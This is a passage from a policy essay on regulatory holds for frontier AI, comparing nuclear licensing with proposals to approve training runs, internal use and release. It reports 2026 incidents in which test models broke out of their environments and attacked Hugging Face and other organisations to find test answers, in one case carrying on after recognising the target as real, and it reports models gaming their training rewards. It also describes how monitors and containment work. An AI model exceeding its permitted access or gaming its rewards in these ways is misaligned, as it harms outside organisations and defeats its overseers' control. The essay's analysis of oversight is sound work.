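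Some of the changes had little or nothing to do with safety. One criterion specified nitrogen for a test of tanks that hold emergency cooling water. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, and compressed air would have worked just as well, but Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment and an exemption to use air. Another criterion required an inspection of certain installed temperature sensor cables before the finding, but the company could not install them until after it had loaded the fuel. In some cases the company needed an amendment to edit a bibliography.

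NRC made the system less rigid. If it had no objection to a proposed change, the company could build to the new design while NRC reviewed the amendment, but would have to undo the work if NRC refused it. NRC also approved requests to merge or delete overlapping criteria, which cut the number of entries from 875 to 398. However, some merged entries were so large that the company could not close them until near the end of construction.

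Fixed criteria reduced NRC's discretion over the final decision, but it still had to use a good deal of discretion in writing and interpreting them. The licence required some tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow without giving values, and NRC and Southern Nuclear disagreed about what that meant. They also disagreed about whether a criterion for security barriers required the company only to inspect their layout or also to show that they worked. Southern Nuclear eventually did the tests. Other criteria incorporated a whole engineering code, so even spatter from welding could count against them, and NRC created a category of minor findings to deal with such cases.

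Setting criteria in advance works best when a regulator can reuse them. Inspectors spent 29% more time than planned on the criteria at unit 3 but 32% less than planned at unit 4, which Nist and Lopez-Santiago attribute mostly to experience with the first unit. A regulator of frontier AI would benefit less from experience, because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. It could still fix some criteria before training, such as how well a safeguard must resist known attacks, but it would probably have to revise them more often than NRC did. Even under NRC's expedited process for simple amendments, the first two reviews took 46 and 63 days.

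## Scaling up training: a proposal for approval before the run

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to pouring the first concrete is starting a training run larger than any before it. *Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, describes in detail how a US regulator could hold up such a run until it had approved the developer's plans. The scheme is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new aircraft designs. While a model was training, the regulator would write the requirements for releasing it, rather than fix the criteria in advance, as at Vogtle, or judge the evidence case by case, as at Hinkley Point C.

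### From first plans to monitoring

The process has five phases, and a project moves from one to the next only when the regulator approves.

| Phase | What the developer provides | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | A report of how much computing power it plans to use | Entry to the process (smaller projects drop out here) |
| Before training | Forecasts of the model's abilities, with safety and security measures | The training run |
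| Training | Test results from saved versions of the model, and a plan of experiments | Formal testing against agreed requirements |
| Testing | Results, and arguments that they meet the requirements | Deployment in a specified environment |
| After deployment | Incident reports and periodic test results | Continued use |

A model would need approval if training it would take more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Salvador took this threshold from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The threshold covers the computing power, or compute, for both pre-training and fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. As of 2024, no model was known to have crossed it. The regulator could also call in a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

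At the next hold, before training, a board of independent experts and senior officials would examine the developer's application. The application must describe the model, its training data and its intended users, and give a timetable for each kind of training. The developer must also forecast the model's scores at a series of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with a tolerance range around each forecast. Its safety measures must cope with abilities somewhat beyond those it expects, and every data centre that trains or stores the model must have adequate security. Training could begin only after the board had verified the forecasts and the measures.

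If the regulator said nothing, the developer would have to keep waiting, as at Hinkley Point C. American drug law began with a weaker rule. A 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962.

During the run, the developer would test each checkpoint and revise its forecasts if a result fell outside the forecast range. If the new forecasts were much higher, the developer would have to strengthen its security. The board could also pause training, for example if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through and was still improving fast.

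Meanwhile, the regulator would draw up the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. In aviation, most requirements come from standing regulations, and the FAA adds special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32. If checkpoints suggested that a model would be able to browse the internet unaided, the regulator might add a condition that it obey websites' limits on automated visitors. Doing this work during training would shorten the wait afterwards.

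After training, the developer would carry out the experiments, using techniques designed to bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator would observe some of them and repeat a sample of its own choosing, with full access to the model. If it could not verify that the model met a requirement, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval in a narrower setting, which Salvador thought developers might prefer. Approval would apply only to the specified environment, such as a public website or internal use by trusted staff, and any other deployment would be illegal.

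Once the model was in use, the regulator could inspect the developer, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval. Developers would have to report any fine-tuning meant to fix safety problems, but could usually keep the model running while they repeated some of the tests. A regulator would now need a firm rule for distinguishing these fixes from capability upgrades, because post-training adds so much to a model's abilities that the concession is no longer as modest as it looked in 2024.

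The main reason for a hold before training, rather than only before release, is that someone could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer never releases the model. Salvador suggested that a first version of the system might cover only release, with the training hold added once models became more tempting to steal.

### Other places to put the hold

Other proposals divide the permissions differently. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, described separate licences for the data centre, for developing a model and for deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need the other two. This makes the company that runs the hardware responsible for protecting it. Smith also described a lighter version that requires a licence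 only for deployment, with conditions on how the developer had trained the model. A developer could then start a run without approval, but would risk being left with an expensive model that it could not sell.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Salvador's figure. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), so it would have needed ControlAI's licence but not Salvador's approval. Data centres would need a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousandth of the capacity at which the 2023 executive order required reports. The plan would also ban some things at any size, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. Developers already use their models for research on the next ones,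 so that ban would affect them far more than a licence for each large run.

Belfield expected a hold to develop gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, then submit a safety case for each one, and might eventually have to wait for approval, as companies already do before launching a rocket.

The forum post *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes one calendar for the whole industry. The regulator would raise the maximum size of training run every 1 January, and companies with registered plans could then begin training. It would evaluate all the models submitted by 30 June together, and on 31 December approve those that had behaved as expected. If none passed, the limit would not change. No company would gain by finishing before the end of June, which removes one reason to cut corners, but a fast developer might have to leave a finished model unused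 for months.

These schemes mostly depend on a decision before training, when the least evidence is available. The run produces more, and Smith wanted licences to depend on evaluations at regular intervals throughout it. Such evaluations do not necessarily create a hold at each checkpoint. Under Salvador's scheme, training would normally continue while the developer tested a saved copy, and would stop only if the board ordered a pause. Under a checkpoint hold, by contrast, the run would stop at a set point until someone allowed it to continue.

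Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after set increases in effective compute. This measure counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power, so a developer cannot avoid a test by training more efficiently. Anthropic later loosened the timing. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment. If so, it would carry out another. The critic objected that "routinely" set no deadline, and wanted a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

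Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the policy around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with provision for external review of the reports. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps that structure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the greater transparency but pointed out that the reports and the roadmap still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The earlier rule at least tied testing to a measurable event, although nobody outside Anthropic could have used it to stop a run.

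### What a developer can know before the run

Developers can predict some things about a model quite accurately. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller models that relate compute and data to loss. Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the actual text. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

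The same report describes a trend that reversed. On one test, models had to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did very well. Salvador noted that some abilities, such as solving difficult mathematics problems, had appeared suddenly, in ways that scaling laws did not necessarily predict. New techniques can also make a forecast wrong after training. When researchers found that models did better if prompted to reason step by step, scores rose at once for every sufficiently capable model.

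A regulator would want to know whether a model will be able to find software flaws or help someone make a weapon, and a good forecast of loss is not enough to determine that. Salvador argued that developers would still have an incentive to forecast honestly. If they predicted too much, they would pay for unnecessary safety measures, and if they predicted too little, the board might pause the run. But the scheme also allows wide tolerance ranges for very novel models, so the check would be loosest for the models that are hardest to predict.

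Security is easier to assess in advance because the data centre, access controls and staff exist before the model does. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels. At the third, a developer could probably stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. According to Belfield, no company met that level in September 2024. If a regulator had required it then, every company would have had to improve its defences before starting a frontier run. The fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states, and Belfield thought companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach it.

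A regulator could also examine the developer's plan for stopping a run. ControlAI would require shutdown procedures, and *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would have companies register, before a run begins, clear criteria for halting it. The timing matters because the largest runs already cost more than $100 million in 2024, which gives a developer halfway through one a strong reason to explain away a bad result. A useful plan would name the test results that trigger a halt and the person who must order it. The regulator could ask for a rehearsal on a small run.

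Consent to train would therefore cover only the next step, like ONR's consent to pour the raft at Hinkley Point C. Before a training run, a regulator could reasonably find that the developer can protect the weights, will test at stated points and can stop the run, but not yet that the model will be safe to use.

### Why compute is a weakening trigger

Regulators use compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas a model's abilities are often known only afterwards. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, since few companies can afford the largest runs. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because this fitted the scaling laws, but acknowledged that later enhancements could add significantly to a model's abilities.

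Those enhancements have since become a bigger problem for the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates. The main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that the shift to inference scaling, in which a finished model uses more compute on each answer, may also undermine the assumptions behind compute thresholds. Two models on the same side of the threshold could then differ greatly in ability.

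Algorithms are improving as well. Salvador cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in roughly 27 months, so by late 2026 a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from the summer of 2024 with about 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips are also getting cheaper. According to one forecast that allows for both trends, training a model as capable as one at the threshold would cost $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024.

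As large training runs became affordable, a regulator with a fixed threshold would receive more and more applications. It would also miss dangerous models that could by then be trained below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but let more of those models through. Salvador saw this as one of the most serious problems with the scheme and suggested several tiers, with reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top.

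A limit on compute may also change what developers work on. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* acknowledges that its plan might encourage leaps in algorithms, which could cause the sudden jumps in ability that the calendar was meant to prevent.

It has also become less clear when training starts and ends. Training and use can overlap, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could also keep training the same base model in small extensions that together amount to a large one, and there may then be no single start for a regulator to delay. Belfield had assumed that each company would carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year, which would give a regulator a few clear moments to intervene.

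Lawmakers have nevertheless kept the threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's law defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ FLOP, but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model and can acquire much of its ability with far less compute. Amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

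*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines alternatives, including the monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would instead allow limits on the growth of capability itself. The best available trigger for a hold on training is probably a combination like Anthropic's old one, with a review after a set increase in effective compute or a set period, whichever comes first. The time limit would catch improvements that the compute figure missed. The developer would still have to calculate effective compute, and a regulator would need enough expertise to dispute the result.

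### The case against drug-style approval

A more basic objection is that regulators cannot approve AI models the way they approve drugs. In drug approval, a regulator requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), whose first author has written a history of the FDA, analyses what makes this process work and finds that several of the conditions it depends on are missing in AI.

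Drug approval relies partly on having a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and the company making the change may not be the one that trained it. It is hard to say when the changed model counts as a new product, or whether test results for one version apply to another.

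Another is knowledge of what could go wrong. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and have enough cases to estimate how likely it is. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the serious harms, and there is no sound way to estimate the probability of many that people can name. Testers also tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

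Enforcement is difficult even in established industries. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 made 85 commitments to do further studies but had fulfilled only 26 five years later. AI developers could conceal tests or whole models, and some might move to countries with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent, and say their argument is not an "impossibility result". In 1906 the US government could only inspect drugs and remove them from the market. In the 1930s it gained the power to review their safety before sale, and in 1962 the power to demand proof that they worked. AI regulators might learn in the same way from reporting rules and better tests. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that proceeding so slowly is dangerous, since the most severe harms could be hard for society to recover from.

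The objection about the product is much weaker against a hold on training than against approval for release. Before a run, the regulator has to identify a company, a data centre and a planned amount of training rather than define the finished product. These are all fairly definite, even if the threshold needs regular revision. Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the possibility of approval before training, because an unreleased model is still worth stealing, whereas an abandoned drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Approving each deployment environment separately, as Salvador proposed, would solve part of the problem for release, but it would not help much once anyone could download and alter the weights.

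The objection that harms are uncertain is harder to answer. Salvador replied that a regulator may not need exact probabilities if it requires developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which is also the British nuclear standard. ONR managed without a numerical score at Hinkley Point C, but engineers understand how reinforced concrete fails, and no one understands frontier models as well. Salvador conceded, and the proposal's critics largely agree, that regulators were unlikely to produce an adequate list of requirements for release without much more research.

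A hold before training is easier to enforce than a hold on using the finished model, because a very large run is hard to hide. It needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and one of a small number of data centres. A finished model is much easier to use in secret. A company could complete an approved run, copy the model and have its own engineers work with it before anyone had approved that use. Salvador ranked this among the hardest problems in the scheme and relied mainly on whistleblowers to expose it.

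## Internal use: models that caused incidents before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Over the next 15 days, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported incidents of their own. All the incidents happened during tests of how well models can attack computer systems, and none involved a member of the public using a model.

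### The incidents

| Models and tester | When | Stage of the model | Harm outside the test | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by OpenAI | July 2026, disclosed 21 July | OpenAI never meant to release the prototype | Intrusion into dozens of Hugging Face's servers, with some private data and credentials taken | OpenAI deactivated the prototype and shut down a service it used for training |
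| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model, in a partner's test environment | From April 2026, disclosed 30 July | The research model was internal; Anthropic did not say whether the other two were already in outside use | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by AISI | Reported 4 August | Under test without its cybersecurity safeguards | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | Anthropic began an analysis and planned an outside review |
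| A Meta model, tested with a partner | Disclosed 5 August | Under test | A break-in at one outside company | Meta disclosed the incident |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the attack the next day.

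The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs reached real organisations. The test environment, run by a partner, was meant to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the target as real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed anything.

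Much less is known about the incident at Meta. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner. The AISI case differs from Anthropic's other three because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Why a hold at release would have come too late

A regulator with power only over releases would never have received an application for OpenAI's prototype. Anthropic also has a powerful internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

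Even for models that are eventually released, the hold would come after the dangerous tests. Developers run these tests before deciding how to release a model, and switch off many of the usual safeguards so the results show its full ability. A stricter rule on release would probably require more of these tests.

The first warning signs at OpenAI came even earlier, while the company was training the models. On 12 May a model that was supposed to work alone left a note asking others for a missing file. On 26 May another reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Staff closed the security holes they had found and resumed testing, and within days the models had found new ones. A hold at the end of training would not have covered the first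 two months of the problem.

The immediate damage was limited. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

### Where internal use begins

Most of these incidents happened before or outside internal use, if internal use begins when a developer's staff and systems start using a model. It is more useful to think of a series of stages, each giving the model access to more of the company.

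| Rung | What the model can reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing, including training on tasks that involve running code | A closed environment on the developer's or a partner's computers | The model gets out, or someone has left the environment open. |
| Use by a few staff | The questions and files that those people give it | Staff rely on faulty work, or give the model more access than they intended. |
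| Permission to change company code | Software, computing clusters and sometimes credentials | The model damages systems, or weakens the controls meant to contain it. |
| Work on training the next model | Training data, experiments and safety research | Faults pass into later models, or false safety results lead the company to trust them. |

Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update described how a model with powerful access inside an organisation could manipulate its systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for example by altering safety research results. Such harm might not show for months. Models have the least access during early testing, but this is also when testers tell them to attack targets, repeat the exercise thousands of times and remove their safeguards.

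Sealed testing most resembles loading fuel into a reactor. Loading fuel at Vogtle produced no power, but it brought the hazardous material into the plant for the first time, and the NRC's hold came just before it. Similarly, a capable model in a test environment does no useful work for the company, but its containment already has to function. Permission to change company code, which first lets the model touch systems the company depends on, is more like raising the reactor's power.

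As at Vogtle, some of the evidence can come only after the hold. Before the first tests of a new model, nobody knows how it will behave, but a regulator can find out whether the test environment is sealed, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop a run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides something like a list of criteria for this rung. It sets out practices that Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt. Before each evaluation, the testers should verify that the environment has no route to the internet. Before a series of runs, they should have the model itself look for ways out, under close human supervision, and confirm that the tasks are solvable. The instructions must state what is off limits, and a monitor must be able to end a run that goes beyond them. Outside testing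 resumed on these terms. An inspector could check most of these practices in a few days, although a model might still find a flaw that its testers had missed, as OpenAI's did.

### How developers control internal use themselves

The clearest example of an internal hold came before these incidents. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic therefore arranged, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026.

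The hold applied to the model's use in agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer. Staff from several teams, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), carried out the review, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called the new review an important detail that others had overlooked.

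A day is very little time to study a new model. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it found problems in its safety processes after it started using the model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier internal versions. ONR could decide quickly on the Hinkley Point C raft because its inspectors already knew the evidence, whereas Anthropic's reviewers were studying a newly created model.

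Anthropic's wider policy relies on reporting. Its Risk Reports cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In its August report, the company cited the recent incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but it did not slow development broadly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, the August report also has a section on a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

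OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It delayed the release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also moved work on Astra into more secure research environments, and much of that work had to stop until the move was complete. By the autumn, the public was using a model called GPT-6 Astra.

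OpenAI conceded that it needed to go beyond the existing framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for stopping work already under way. Automated monitors track what the more capable models do in training and tests that involve tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

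The default is therefore to stop, as it is when ONR has not given consent. But here everyone who decides works for the company, and some of them belong to the teams whose work they would be stopping.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to a nuclear consent on paper. The company already conducted safety case reviews before external launches, and in September 2025 it said it would extend them to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research.

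Developers have held back other kinds of work as well.

| What the company held back | When | For how long | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: widespread internal use of Mythos Preview | February 2026 | 24 hours | An alignment review |
| Anthropic: changes to the environments in which it trains models | April 2026 | About a month | Testing, repair and fresh certification |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Summer 2026 | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | New monitoring and, for some, a manual review |
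| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Summer 2026 | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer 2026 | Still on hold on 26 August | Evidence from smaller runs |

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, can also reward cheating. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments because of the same risk, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of them.

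No law required these sacrifices. But the controls left a serious gap in the monitoring of evaluations. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that went wrong. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had also missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

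Some human reviewers at Anthropic weakened a working control by dismissing its correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. As a result, the company used those environments for longer than it should have.

### The cost of making developers wait

The main objection to a hold on internal use is that it would burden developers more than any other hold. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day worked by a person. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Unlike a hold on release, which delays sales, a hold on internal use could slow the research behind every later model, including research on safety.

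OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a developer loses less from a hold than these figures imply. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A hold on a new model leaves the previous one in use, so the developer loses only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage may still be large, and work on an older model may not produce equally useful research.

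The same figures weaken the case for using a hold to slow AI development overall. If researchers can switch to a model just below the threshold, most of the work will continue. A hold of this kind can still keep a particular model away from sensitive systems, which is a narrower but worthwhile aim.

Safeguards also cost money after the hold ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, and the company seemed more troubled by the delays to its research.

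Competition makes it harder for a developer to accept such delays alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. After OpenAI's pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remark, noted that nothing guarantees they will. A legal hold would at least impose the same wait on every developer in a country. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

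The burden of a hold also depends on which level of access requires consent. A regulator could let a few staff use a new model straight away, under supervision, and require consent only before the model is allowed to change important code. The supervised use would produce some of the evidence for deciding whether to consent. Requiring consent for every new version at every level of access would be far more burdensome, because developers make many versions of a model during training.

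### Whether outsiders could check

A second objection is that nobody outside the company can see whether it is complying with a hold. The incidents support this objection. Hugging Face could tell that it was under attack, but not by whom. Anthropic itself did not learn of incidents dating back to April until it looked for them in July, so an honest report to a regulator in June would have left them out.

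Reporting rules alone would not solve this. California's summaries of the risks from internal use are only quarterly, and the SAFE AI Act's provision for testing before use is still a proposal. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report certain serious events, but only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording, drafted eight days before the OpenAI incident was disclosed, could exempt similar incidents because OpenAI's began in a structured test.

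Regulators could put inspectors inside the companies, as the NRC does at American nuclear plants, where resident inspectors can watch the work and read the records every day. At an AI developer, an inspector could see the monitoring system's alerts, attend the review before a model moves to the next stage, and check what each version is permitted to do. An inspector who already knew the systems could also take part in a 24-hour review without adding weeks to it.

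Companies have shown that they can give outsiders this sort of access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with the research group Redwood Research, and they published their own report. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, using unpublished material. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas a nuclear regulator that reached the same view of a safety case could refuse consent.

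Resident inspectors would still miss things. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May, but the right people didn't understand them, and an inspector might have done no better. The tests that went wrong at Anthropic and Meta involved outside partners, so an inspector would need access to those partners too. ONR warns that early involvement can compromise its inspectors' independence, and that risk is greater for someone who works beside the same engineers all year. The NRC can draw on decades of experience of what a well-run plant looks like, while an AI inspectorate would have to recruit people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the developers, and most of those people already work for the developers.

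## External release: the withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down two models it had already released. The order gave nobody the power to delay a release, so officials imposed the hold afterward and looked to export law for the authority.

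### What the executive order offered

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the security of computer systems. Section 3, which concerns AI models, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, but they don't have to publish the threshold.

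The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which they completed in August. Under the order's plan, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

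The 30 days come before a limited preview, although some press reports described them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the preview may last. A model could therefore remain available only to the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

The length of the review had caused the most argument. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign a draft that allowed up to 90 days for review and had the same licensing clause, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* reported that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump called off the signing because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped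 his opposition after the White House cut the period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable change, a requirement that the agencies also consult the commerce secretary.

None of these periods was a hold. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials had finished testing, or while they still disagreed with the developer. The developer could apparently go ahead, because the scheme is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that major developers might decline to take part.

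### From launch to shutdown and back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. |
| 11–12 June | Amazon's chief executive passes his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the treasury secretary. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts down both models worldwide. |
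| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions. |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department. |
| 18 June | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives send the department 12 questions. |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sues the government. |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5. |
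| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AISI among those who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company said the government had also approved the release.

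Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning asking the company to withdraw the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

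Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

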